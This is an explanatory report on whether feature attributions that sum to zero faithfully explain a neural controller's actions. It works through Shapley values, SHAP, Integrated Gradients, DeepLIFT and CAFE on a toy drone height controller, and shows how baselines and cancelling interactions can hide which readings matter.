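# Whether feature attributions that sum to zero are faithful explanations of a neural controller's actions

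## What does a feature attribution say about a controller's action?

A neural controller is a neural network that turns a machine's current sensor readings into an action, such as a thrust, a torque or a steering angle. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts it to increase the numerical reward it collects. Researchers in that field call the trained network a policy. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, point out that to a control engineer the policy is a controller.

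A feature attribution is one way to explain a single action of a neural controller. It assigns each input reading, or feature, a signed number as its share in the action. In the most widely used methods, these numbers add up to the difference between the controller's action and a baseline action, which represents what the controller would do with no information.

Controllers of this kind already fly drones. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes an early case in which a single network mapped the state of a four-rotor drone directly to motor commands. The network steadied the drone even after it was thrown upside down at 5 metres per second, and took about 7 microseconds to compute each command. In *MonoRace* (2026), a network also computes a racing drone's low-level motor commands directly. It was trained in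 a simulation that describes the drone with 17 numbers: position, velocity, orientation, rates of rotation and the speeds of the four motors. *RAPTOR* (2025) reports that one network flew ten different quadrotors.

Nobody can read the reason for an action from the weights of such a network, which is a serious obstacle in some fields. de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it would be unwise to certify an aircraft whose control algorithm people only partly understand. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) makes a similar case for controllers that act on fast airflows, where a failure can damage a structure or cut an engine's thrust. In that setting, the hope is that attributions will pick out sensors close to the physical instability the controller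 is supposed to suppress, which would be some evidence that the controller is responding to that instability.

### Three controllers and their explanations

Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, trained a network to drive a simulated car along a single-lane road, saving energy while keeping to the speed limits. The network receives seven readings: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. It outputs one number between −1 (maximum braking) and +1 (maximum acceleration). 270 metres into a test route, the car was travelling at 21.7 metres per second where the limit was 33.3, and the network chose full acceleration, +1.0.

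Liessner and colleagues explained that choice using SHAP, a family of methods defined in the next pages. The baseline action was 0.08. The car's speed contributed −0.78, its previous acceleration +0.09 and the current speed limit +1.45, which leaves about +0.16 for the other four readings together. They conclude that the car accelerates fully mainly because the limit is high. This is a natural reading of the numbers, but whether it is correct depends on what "because" means.

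De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen instead hoped to recover the control law that their network had learned. The network moves the control surfaces of a simulated Cessna Citation, a small business jet. They flew the jet close to a stall and at large sideslip angles, where its behaviour is far from linear, and plotted the attribution of each reading against the reading's value. A more positive pitch rate, for instance, went with a more positive elevator deflection, which pushes the nose back down. The curves were close to straight lines even in these conditions, although the slope seemed to shift continually as the controller adapted.

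The robot arm that Remman and colleagues studied has to push or pull a lever to a target angle. Its network takes eight readings (joint angles, gripper opening, distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles) and produces four outputs, so every decision needs four sets of attributions, one per output. At one moment while the arm was pushing, seven of the eight readings had negative attributions for the gripper output. A negative output closes the gripper, and the researchers took this to mean that most of the situation favoured keeping it closed.

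*Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) reports an earlier experiment with a lever, in which SHAP mostly matched intuition but ranked the arm's joint angles as rather unimportant. This is odd for a network whose job is to move those joints. The paper suggests that correlations between the readings may have distorted the estimate, but the network may also have made little use of the joint angles. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan describe the central difficulty in testing any attribution method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). When an attribution looks wrong, the fault may lie in the network or in the method, and the attribution alone cannot show which. Their answer was to argue from mathematical properties that any good method should have, and most of the theory takes the same approach.

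### A drone that holds its height

A very small controller is enough to show how the methods work. Suppose a drone has to hold a set height and its controller receives two readings: $e$, how many metres the drone is below its target, and $w$, its climb rate in metres per second. The output $u$ is thrust relative to the thrust needed to hover, so $u = 0$ means "hover". Controller A computes

$$u = 2e - w.$$

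This rule sensibly pushes the drone upward harder the further it is below its target, and eases off more the faster it is already climbing. When the drone is 1 metre low and climbing at 2 metres per second, $e = 1$ and $w = 2$, so the action is $2 \times 1 - 2 = 0$.

Explaining this action requires a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this requirement by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For an image classifier, they use a black image to represent absence. For the drone, the natural choice is $e = 0$, $w = 0$, a drone at rest at its target height, where controller A also outputs 0. A baseline may also be a set of inputs, in which case the baseline action is the average output over the set. In every case, the person explaining the action chooses the baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje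 (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise asking what one wants to measure differences against.

Write $F$ for the function the network computes, $x$ for the input, $x'$ for the baseline and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the attributions of the $n$ features. The property that the attributions account for the whole difference is

$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n = F(x) - F(x').$$

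Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, list completeness, summation-to-delta and efficiency as names for this property, and the literature on SHAP adds "local accuracy". This report uses "completeness".

For the drone, completeness forces the two attributions to cancel, since the action and the baseline action are both 0. The methods below all give +2 to the height error and −2 to the climb rate. In words: compared with a drone at rest on target, being a metre low accounts for 2 extra units of thrust, and climbing at 2 metres per second takes 2 units away. (A zero sum can come about in other ways too, some of them much less informative.)

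An attribution has the same units as the action and is not a sensitivity. Controller A reacts twice as strongly to a metre of height error as to a metre per second of climb, but the two attributions are the same size because the climb rate is twice as far from its baseline. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an investment example. If capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, an extra dollar earns far more in the second. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000. Ancona and colleagues call the slope a local attribution and the share of the total a global one. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all produce global attributions.

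### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members when some contribute more than others and the contributions depend on who else is present. Members join the group one at a time, and each member gets credit for the change in earnings when they join. A member's share, now called the Shapley value, is the average of that credit over all possible joining orders.

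Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament of 100 seats in which parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. A vote needs a majority to pass, so it needs the support of at least two parties, and whichever party joins second completes the majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible joining orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. C therefore has as much power over the result with 2 seats as A or B has with 49.

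For a controller, the members of the group are the features and the thing to divide is the output. The missing ingredient is a rule for what the controller would output if only some of the features were known. This rule is the characteristic function, $v$. For a set $S$ of features, $v(S)$ is the output with only those features known; $v(\varnothing)$ is then the baseline action, and with $N$ as the full set, $v(N)$ is the action actually taken. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

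$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore averages this change over all orders, with each set $S$ appearing only once.

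For the drone, let an unknown reading take its baseline value of 0. Then $v(\varnothing) = 0$. With only the height error known the output is $v(\{e\}) = 2 \times 1 - 0 = 2$, with only the climb rate known it is $v(\{w\}) = 0 - 2 = -2$, and with both known it is 0. Two features allow two orders:

| Order | Output at each step | Share of $e$ | Share of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$, then $w$ | 0, 2, 0 | +2 | −2 |
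| $w$, then $e$ | 0, −2, 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Average | | +2 | −2 |

The order makes no difference here, since controller A adds up its two terms without letting either affect the other.

The table also shows why Shapley values are complete. Along any order, each step starts from the output at which the previous step ended, so the intermediate outputs cancel. With the features numbered in the order in which they become known, the steps add up to

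$$[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)] + [v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})] + \dots + [v(N) - v(N \setminus \{n\})] = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

Such a sum telescopes. The outputs for partly known inputs cancel, so the total depends only on the outputs when none and when all of the inputs are known. Every order therefore gives the same total, and so does the average over orders.

### The four axioms

Completeness alone would not make anyone prefer Shapley values, since many divisions add up. The main argument in their favour is a uniqueness theorem. Beechey and colleagues state it with four axioms, first for games, then for ordinary models and then for policies:

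- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. This is completeness.
- Linearity: if one characteristic function is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them receive equal shares.
- Nullity: a feature that makes no difference to any set receives zero.

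The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. In outline, the proof starts with a simple game in which a group $T$ earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Nullity gives zero to everyone outside $T$, symmetry gives equal shares to everyone inside it, and efficiency makes those shares $1/|T|$. Once the baseline value is subtracted, any characteristic function is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity fixes its shares too. The proof also shows that features share equally any effect that appears only when all of them are known.

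Each axiom is needed. Beechey and colleagues mistakenly remark in passing that nullity follows from the other three, but a rule that splits the total evenly among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but not nullity. Such a rule would be useless as an explanation, because it would give the climb rate half the credit for the action of a controller $u = 2e$ that ignores the climb rate. Dropping efficiency instead allows the Banzhaf value, a rival rule from the study of voting power, whose shares need not add up to the total.

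The argument is as strong as a proof for anyone who accepts the axioms and has settled on a characteristic function $v$. But the theorem takes $v$ as given, and a network does not come with one. The network computes an output only when it has all its readings, so somebody has to decide what it means for some of them to be "unknown".

### From Shapley values to SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) handle missing readings by averaging. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. The baseline action is the average output over a set of background inputs, such as a record of earlier flights. The average can account for how the missing readings depend on the known ones (the conditional version) or treat them as independent (the marginal version), and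 the two versions can give different attributions.

Lundberg and Lee gave a second form of the uniqueness result, for explanations that consist of a base value plus one number per feature. They set three conditions: the base value and the numbers must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of which other features are known, its attribution must not fall. The last condition is called consistency. Only Shapley values meet all three, again for a fixed way of representing missing features. Several older methods do not, and Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP as the measure those methods were approximating.

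For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution simplifies to its weight times the amount by which its value exceeds its average. If height error and climb rate both average zero over the drone's background flights, controller A's attributions are $2 \times (1 - 0) = +2$ for height error and $-1 \times (2 - 0) = -2$ for climb rate, as before.

Attributions for real controllers have to be approximated because, as Remman and colleagues note, an exact calculation must evaluate the model for all $2^n$ subsets of the features. Explaining one action would take 256 evaluations for the robot arm's eight readings and 131,072 for a drone state of 17 numbers, and each evaluation is itself an average over background inputs. Kernel SHAP, one of the methods Lundberg and Lee introduced, evaluates only a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The empty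 set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the fitted numbers to start at the baseline and add up to the action. Deep SHAP is faster still and works backwards through the layers of the network. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen used it for the Cessna, and *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) used it for a drone. The sums in such practical work are often approximate. Liessner and colleagues, for example, note that their seven SHAP values and the base value add up to roughly the car's action.

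### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues started with the obvious measure of how much a reading matters to a network, the slope of the output with respect to that reading. The slope at the input can mislead, however, because a network's output can level off. Their example is a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a method that uses only that slope gives $x$ no credit, although the output changed only because $x$ moved from 0 to 2. Controllers are prone to this problem. The Cessna network's output levels off at the limits of the control surfaces, and any motor has a maximum thrust.

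Integrated Gradients therefore collects slopes all along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

The point inside $F$ is the baseline at $t = 0$ and the input at $t = 1$, and the integral is the average slope in feature $i$ along the line between them. Multiplying this average by the feature's change from baseline to input gives its attribution. In the flattening example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which is correct.

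For controller A, the line runs from a drone at rest on target to one that is a metre low and climbing at 2 metres per second. The slope of $u$ is 2 in $e$ and −1 in $w$ everywhere, so these are also the average slopes along the line. The attribution is $1 \times 2 = +2$ for the height error and $2 \times (-1) = -2$ for the climb rate.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(t)$ be the output at the point $t$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the rate at which $g$ changes is the sum over all features of the slope in each feature times the distance that feature has to travel:

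$$g'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, and integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, closed a small gap in the argument that Sundararajan and colleagues published. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and output zero for a negative one, so the network's output has kinks where no slope exists. The original proposition required only that the function be continuous and have a slope almost everywhere, which is not enough. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its slopes add up to 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas require instead that there be a fixed limit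 to how steeply the output can change, and that slopes exist at almost every point of the line itself. Common networks meet the first condition. The second can fail in special cases: $\max(x, y)$, the larger of two numbers, has a kink along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the slopes used in the formula do not exist there. In practice a computer also replaces the integral with a sum over, typically, 20 to 300 points, which introduces a small numerical error.

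Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along the straight line from baseline to input, has its own axioms. Only methods that add up slopes along some path between those points satisfy all four of these conditions: completeness, linearity, zero attribution for any variable on which the function does not depend, and identical attributions for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. Lerma and Lucas found curved paths that also satisfy this condition as stated, but they saw no reason to give up the straight line, which is the simplest choice.

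Shapley values with a single baseline also average over paths from the baseline to the input. Each path follows the edges of a box, changing one reading at a time, and the Shapley value averages over all $n!$ such paths, whereas Integrated Gradients uses the diagonal. All these paths give the same attributions on controller A, but they can differ on other functions. For example, if the function returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the diagonal, while Shapley values give 1/2 to each. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective".

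### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network once on the input and once on a baseline, which they call the reference input, and records how much each unit's activity differs between the two runs. It then distributes the difference in output backward, layer by layer, to the features. Where a unit adds up weighted signals, each signal gets its weight times its own difference. Where a unit applies a nonlinear function to a single signal, as a ReLU does, the method uses the ratio of the output difference to the input difference instead of the slope. A unit can therefore pass credit back even when its slope is zero, and one backward pass is enough for all the features.

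Controller A is linear, so the height error receives $2 \times 1$ and the climb rate $-1 \times 2$. The attributions sum exactly to the change in output because each step passes on all of the difference it receives, hence the name summation-to-delta. Ancona and colleagues found that the simplest version of DeepLIFT loses this property, also called completeness, in some networks that multiply signals together, such as the LSTM, a common type with memory. Their example is the product of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. With a zero baseline and an input of $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1, but the rules assign 1 to each feature, for a total of 2.

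Ancona and colleagues also proved that the methods they compared, including DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and removing one feature at a time, all give the same attributions on a linear model. Controller A is linear, so these methods agree on it, which makes it the easiest case for feature attribution.

### What "faithful" can mean

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, judged against a stated claim about the model's behaviour or workings. It is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is true.

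The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility comes from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a program's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. They also found that researchers had no consistent formal definition of faithfulness and were each testing something slightly different. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open problem, because researchers can assess it only through indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

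"Reasoning process" is an awkward phrase for a controller that maps two readings to a thrust. It helps to replace it with claims we can check. People who call the drone's +2 and −2 faithful might mean any of at least four such claims.

One reading of a feature attribution is just that the attributions add up to the action minus the baseline action. The proofs above guarantee this for controller A.

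A reader who sees "climb rate: −2" may also expect that a drone at the same height but not climbing would get 2 more units of thrust. This is a claim about an input the controller did not receive. It is true of Controller A, since $2 \times 1 - 0 = 2$, but only because that controller is linear.

People may also mean the mechanism, the internal steps by which the network produces its output. One network could compute $2e - w$ in a single step, while another could use a hundred units to compute the same function indirectly. Integrated Gradients gives both networks the same attributions by design, as do Shapley values with a given baseline. DeepLIFT can give them different attributions, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a flaw because they think credit for an output should not depend on implementation details. An engineer who wants to know what happens inside the network would disagree.

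Finally, the claim may be about success, for example, that the drone holds its height because of a certain reading. Beechey and colleagues insist on separating an agent's behaviour from its outcomes. In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction, reads a road sign and turns right. The direction on the sign explains the turn, but it doesn't affect how far the car travels, because the road to the left leads to the same destination and is equally long.

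## What does it mean when the attributions sum to zero?

When the attributions for a single action sum to zero, as the drone's +2 and −2 do under controller A, completeness guarantees only that the action equals the baseline action.

Attributions can also add up to zero for reasons that have nothing to do with the action matching the baseline. There are three sums to keep apart:

| What someone adds up | When the result is zero |
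|---|---|
| All features' attributions, for one action in one state | When the action equals the baseline action |
| One feature's attributions for all available actions, in one state | Always, if the outputs are action probabilities |
| One feature's attributions over many states | Usually, if the same states also supply the baseline |

Only the sum over features carries information about a particular action. The sums over actions and over states are zero almost regardless of what the controller has learned.

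### Adding over actions

The drone's controller outputs a single thrust, but many controllers choose from a short list of actions and output a probability for each. Each probability has its own attributions. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) describes this as a one-versus-rest comparison, because each set of attributions is for one action against all the others combined.

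Beechey and colleagues work through the case of their self-driving car at the junction, where the road sign shows a direction and a distance. Suppose the car follows the arrow if the direction is known and otherwise turns left or right at random. The probability of turning right is then 0.5 with neither reading known, 1 with only the direction, 0.5 with only the distance, and 1 with both. In either order, the direction adds 0.5 and the distance adds nothing. The probability of turning left falls by the same amounts:

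| Feature | Turn left | Turn right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column follow from the axioms. Write $v_a(S)$ for the probability of action $a$ when only the features in $S$ are known. Then, for any feature $i$,

$$\sum_a \phi_i(v_a) = \phi_i\Bigl(\sum_a v_a\Bigr) = \phi_i(1) = 0.$$

The first step follows from linearity. The second holds because the action probabilities add up to 1 whichever readings are known. Revealing a feature never changes a characteristic function that always equals 1, so every feature gets zero by nullity. The argument works for any number of actions, provided the same rule for unknown readings is used for every action. In another example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent moves clockwise around a grid of four squares. On one square, the square's number gets an attribution of +0.625 for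 the correct move, north, and −0.125, −0.125 and −0.375 for the other three.

With two actions, then, the −0.5 for left gives no information beyond the +0.5 for right. The zero total also doesn't indicate uncertainty, because this car turns right with probability 1. Summing a feature's attributions over all actions can't measure its overall influence, because the sum is zero for every feature. Attributions need not sum to zero for controllers with several continuous outputs, such as the robot arm, whose four outputs have no fixed total.

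### Averaging over states

Beechey and colleagues prove in their Proposition 45 that each feature's attributions average to zero over the states the controller visits. An engineer who wants to know which readings matter over a whole flight, rather than for one action, therefore can't learn this from the average.

The proposition has two conditions. First, the average must weight each state by how often the controller visits it in the long run (the steady-state distribution). Second, the characteristic function must be conditional over that same distribution, meaning that its value for a set of known features $S$ is the average output over all visited states that share those features' values.

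The proof takes one fixed set $S$ and averages $v_s(S)$ over the visited states $s$. Each $v_s(S)$ is itself the average output of a group of states, those that agree on the features in $S$. Averaging the group averages, with each group weighted by its size, gives the overall average output:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[v_s(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[F(s)\bigr] \quad \text{for every } S.$$

The Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences $v_s(S \cup \{i\}) - v_s(S)$. Both terms have the same average, so each difference averages to zero, and so does the Shapley value. Beechey and colleagues state the result for action probabilities, but the same steps work for a continuous action such as thrust.

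On its route, the car meets two signs equally often, one pointing right with 10 miles to go and one pointing left with 2 miles to go. Under the conditional rule, either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the sign, so the two features share the credit. For the action "turn right", each feature gets +0.25 at the first sign and −0.25 at the second. Each feature's average is therefore zero, even though the car obeys every sign.

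The efficiency axiom is too weak to imply this result, although Beechey and colleagues say that it does. If the baseline action equals the average action, efficiency makes the *total* over all features average to zero, but each feature's average can still be nonzero. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) gives a regression example. The function is $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, the two inputs are independent and normally distributed around 0, and the average output is 2. Hentschel explained a million inputs with Integrated Gradients. Each feature's attributions averaged 0.00 when the baselines were drawn from all the inputs. When the baselines were restricted to inputs whose output is close to 2, the averages were +0.44 for $x_1$ and −0.44 for $x_2$, which still sum to zero.

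In the marginal version of SHAP, which ignores any dependence between known and unknown readings, each feature's attributions average to zero even when readings are correlated, provided the background set consists of the same states that the engineer wants to explain. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows in Theorem 1 that SHAP values for a background set are the average of the SHAP values for each baseline in it. Swapping input and baseline reverses the sign of every Shapley value, since each path from baseline to input becomes a path back. An average over all pairs of states contains every pair in both directions, so each feature's attributions cancel. If the background set differs from the explained states and merely has the same average action, the total must still average to zero, but the attributions for individual features need not.

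A signed average is therefore close to useless as a measure of importance. The usual global score takes absolute values first. For feature $j$ over $m$ explained states, *φ-Table* (2025) gives it as

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} |\phi_{kj}|.$$

In Hentschel's example, this turns the two averages of 0.00 into 1.78 and 0.80. The score has no sign, however, and *φ-Table* warns that a high-ranking feature may not push the output consistently up or down. When Beechey and colleagues explain an agent's success by attributing the reward it goes on to collect, instead of its action, the averages need not be zero, because the baseline is no longer an average over states.

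### What a zero sum does not mean

A controller can be active when its feature attributions sum to zero. The drone's action is thrust relative to hover, so at zero the four motors are still carrying its whole weight. For the simulated car that Liessner and colleagues studied, the baseline action was 0.08, so a zero sum would mean that the car was accelerating gently.

The controller is not undecided either. Controller A outputs exactly 0 at $e = 1$, $w = 2$, which is a sensible action because the drone is already climbing and needs no extra push. A moment later, when the drone is 0.9 metres low and still climbing at 2 metres per second, the output is −0.2 and the climb begins to slow.

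Controller A's attributions at least make it obvious that both readings matter. Now take controller C, which computes

$$u = 3\,\bigl|e - w/2\bigr|.$$

This controller would fly a drone poorly because it never reduces thrust below hover, but a network could compute it. At $e = 1$, $w = 2$ it outputs $3 \times |1 - 1| = 0$, as controller A does, and it also outputs 0 at the baseline. It outputs $3 \times |1 - 0| = 3$ when only the height error is known and $3 \times |0 - 1| = 3$ when only the climb rate is known.

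| Order | Output at each step | Share of $e$ | Share of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$, then $w$ | 0, 3, 0 | +3 | −3 |
| $w$, then $e$ | 0, 3, 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Both Shapley values for controller C are zero, yet resetting either reading to its baseline changes the action by 3. The same reset changes controller A's action by only 2. Anyone who compared the two explanations would conclude that controller A uses both readings and controller C uses neither.

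In controller A one feature cancels the other, and the attributions show this. In controller C each feature cancels itself, because it raises the output when it becomes known first and lowers it when it becomes known second, and the average hides both effects. Each feature has an effect of +3 on its own, and their interaction adds −6, which Shapley values split equally, so each feature's attribution is $3 - 3 = 0$.

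Integrated Gradients does no better. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) runs along the crease of the absolute value, $e = w/2$, where the gradient is undefined. This is the special case that Lerma and Lucas identified. Common software sets the gradient there to zero, so it would give both inputs an attribution of 0.

Taking absolute values over many states does not necessarily solve the problem. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) examined the common practice of dropping features with low global scores and showed that a feature's SHAP value can be 0 at every point in the data even though the function clearly depends on it. This can also happen with controller C. Suppose the climb rate is exactly twice the height error in every recorded state, and these states also serve as the background set. The controller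 outputs 0 in all of them. Under the marginal version, knowing either reading alone raises the average output by the same amount, and knowing both brings it back to 0. Both readings therefore score zero in every state and globally. An engineer who removed the climb rate on this evidence would change the controller's actions badly.

One possible repair is to take absolute values before averaging. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which applies Shapley values to consumer surveys simulated by language models, considers a function of two edits to a question. The function is −1 if both edits are present or both absent, and +1 if only one is present. Each edit's effects are +2 and −2, which average to zero, but their absolute values average to 2. For controller C, the same method gives 3 for each reading. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*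 (2022) suggests separating a feature's own effect from its share of joint effects and adding up their sizes, which for controller C gives $3 + 3 = 6$. Both repairs show that the readings matter, but they lose completeness, because the numbers no longer add up to the change in action.

### Scoring positive and negative influence separately

*CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to keep completeness and still show the conflict. Its motivating example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but the model may discount it if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. An explanation that assigns zero to both inputs would hide this interaction.

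Their small test case closely resembles controller C. It is a network that computes XNOR, which equals 1 when its two binary inputs match and 0 when they differ. The output is 1 at both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). At (1, 1), the two inputs cancel inside each of the two hidden units, so both units stay at zero and the output comes entirely from a constant, or bias, in the last layer. Integrated Gradients, two versions of DeepLIFT and the other methods they compared all assigned zero to both inputs, even though one of the DeepLIFT versions was designed specifically to expose cancelled signals.

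CAFE gives each feature one score for its upward influence and one for its downward influence. It starts with each feature's difference from the baseline and carries increases and decreases through the network separately. At each ReLU, it estimates how far the increases could have moved the unit if the decreases had not cancelled them, and does the same for the decreases. A setting between 0 and 1, the conflict sensitivity, determines how much these cancelled effects count. At full sensitivity, each XNOR input scores +1 and −1 and the bias scores 1.

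Controller C can be built from two ReLUs in the same way, as $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(e - w/2) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w/2 - e)$. CAFE's rules then give each reading scores of both +3 and −3. The scores still sum to zero, as completeness requires, but nobody would take them to mean that the readings are irrelevant. For controller A, the height error scores only +2 and the climb rate only −2, so the two controllers no longer look misleadingly alike.

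The evidence that CAFE works better in general is mixed. Dejl and colleagues generated artificial data from a rule in which some features cancel others, and used that rule to work out the expected attributions. In their smallest test with ReLUs, the typical error was 0.35 for CAFE at full sensitivity, 1.59 for sampled Shapley values and 3.18 for Integrated Gradients. The margins were much smaller on five real datasets, where they measured how poorly each method's attributions predicted the network's response to altered inputs. On home-equity loan data with small alterations, CAFE's best score was 11.64, compared with 12.23 for sampled Shapley values (lower is better). On census income data, a variant of SHAP did slightly better than CAFE.

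More importantly, for these comparisons Dejl and colleagues merged each feature's two scores into one by subtracting the negative from the positive. That would turn the XNOR result back into zeros. The tests therefore do not measure the benefit of showing the two scores side by side, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

CAFE's scores also depend on how the network is wired. A network could compute controller A as $3e - e - w$, with the two height terms in separate units. The output is the same for every input, but the height error now gets scores of +3 and −1 instead of +2 and 0, an apparent conflict that comes only from the wiring.

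### How the baseline produces the zero

All the zeros so far depend on comparing the drone with one at rest on target. Keep controller A and the state $e = 1$, $w = 2$, and change only the baseline:

| Baseline $(e, w)$ | Baseline action | Attribution of $e$ | Attribution of $w$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 2) | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
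| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the baseline (0.5, 2), a drone half a metre low and climbing just as fast, the attributions sum to 1 because the action, still 0, is now 1 unit above the baseline action. The climb rate gets zero attribution because it has the same value in both states, even though the controller uses it as much as before. In *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks*, Busch, Zečević and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in networks trained on optimisation problems. With a baseline at the origin, a corner of the allowed region on the horizontal axis got attribution only for the horizontal coordinate. They conclude that such attributions make sense only relative to their baseline, and that a suitable baseline is often not obvious.

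Controller A also outputs 0 at the baseline (2, 4), so the attributions still sum to zero, but both change sign. Compared with a drone that is lower and climbing faster, this one has less height error, which reduces thrust, and a lower climb rate, which increases it. Both explanations are true of controller A, but they use different baselines, and the zero sum does not distinguish them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point with the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. From (1, 0), where the product is also 0, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1.

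The meaning of an all-zero baseline can depend on the units or coding of the inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model with gender as an input. Relative to the all-zero baseline, being male gets an attribution of 0 under one coding and −10 under the reverse coding, though the predictions are identical. The same problem could arise with the drone's altimeter. If the target is 10 metres and the controller receives altitude $h$ instead of height error, controller A becomes $u = 2(10 - h) - w$. The all-zero baseline is now a drone on the ground, where the output is 20. For the same flight state as before, $h = 9$ and $w = 2$, the attributions become −18 and −2.

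### Which baseline suits a controller

Many controllers have an equilibrium, a state in which the right action is to leave things as they are. This gives them a natural baseline candidate that image classifiers lack. For the drone, it is rest at the target height. The baseline action then has a physical meaning, hover thrust, and an engineer can check in a simulator that it holds the drone still. This fits advice from Google, cited in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), to use a single baseline only when there is an informative reference value for comparison.

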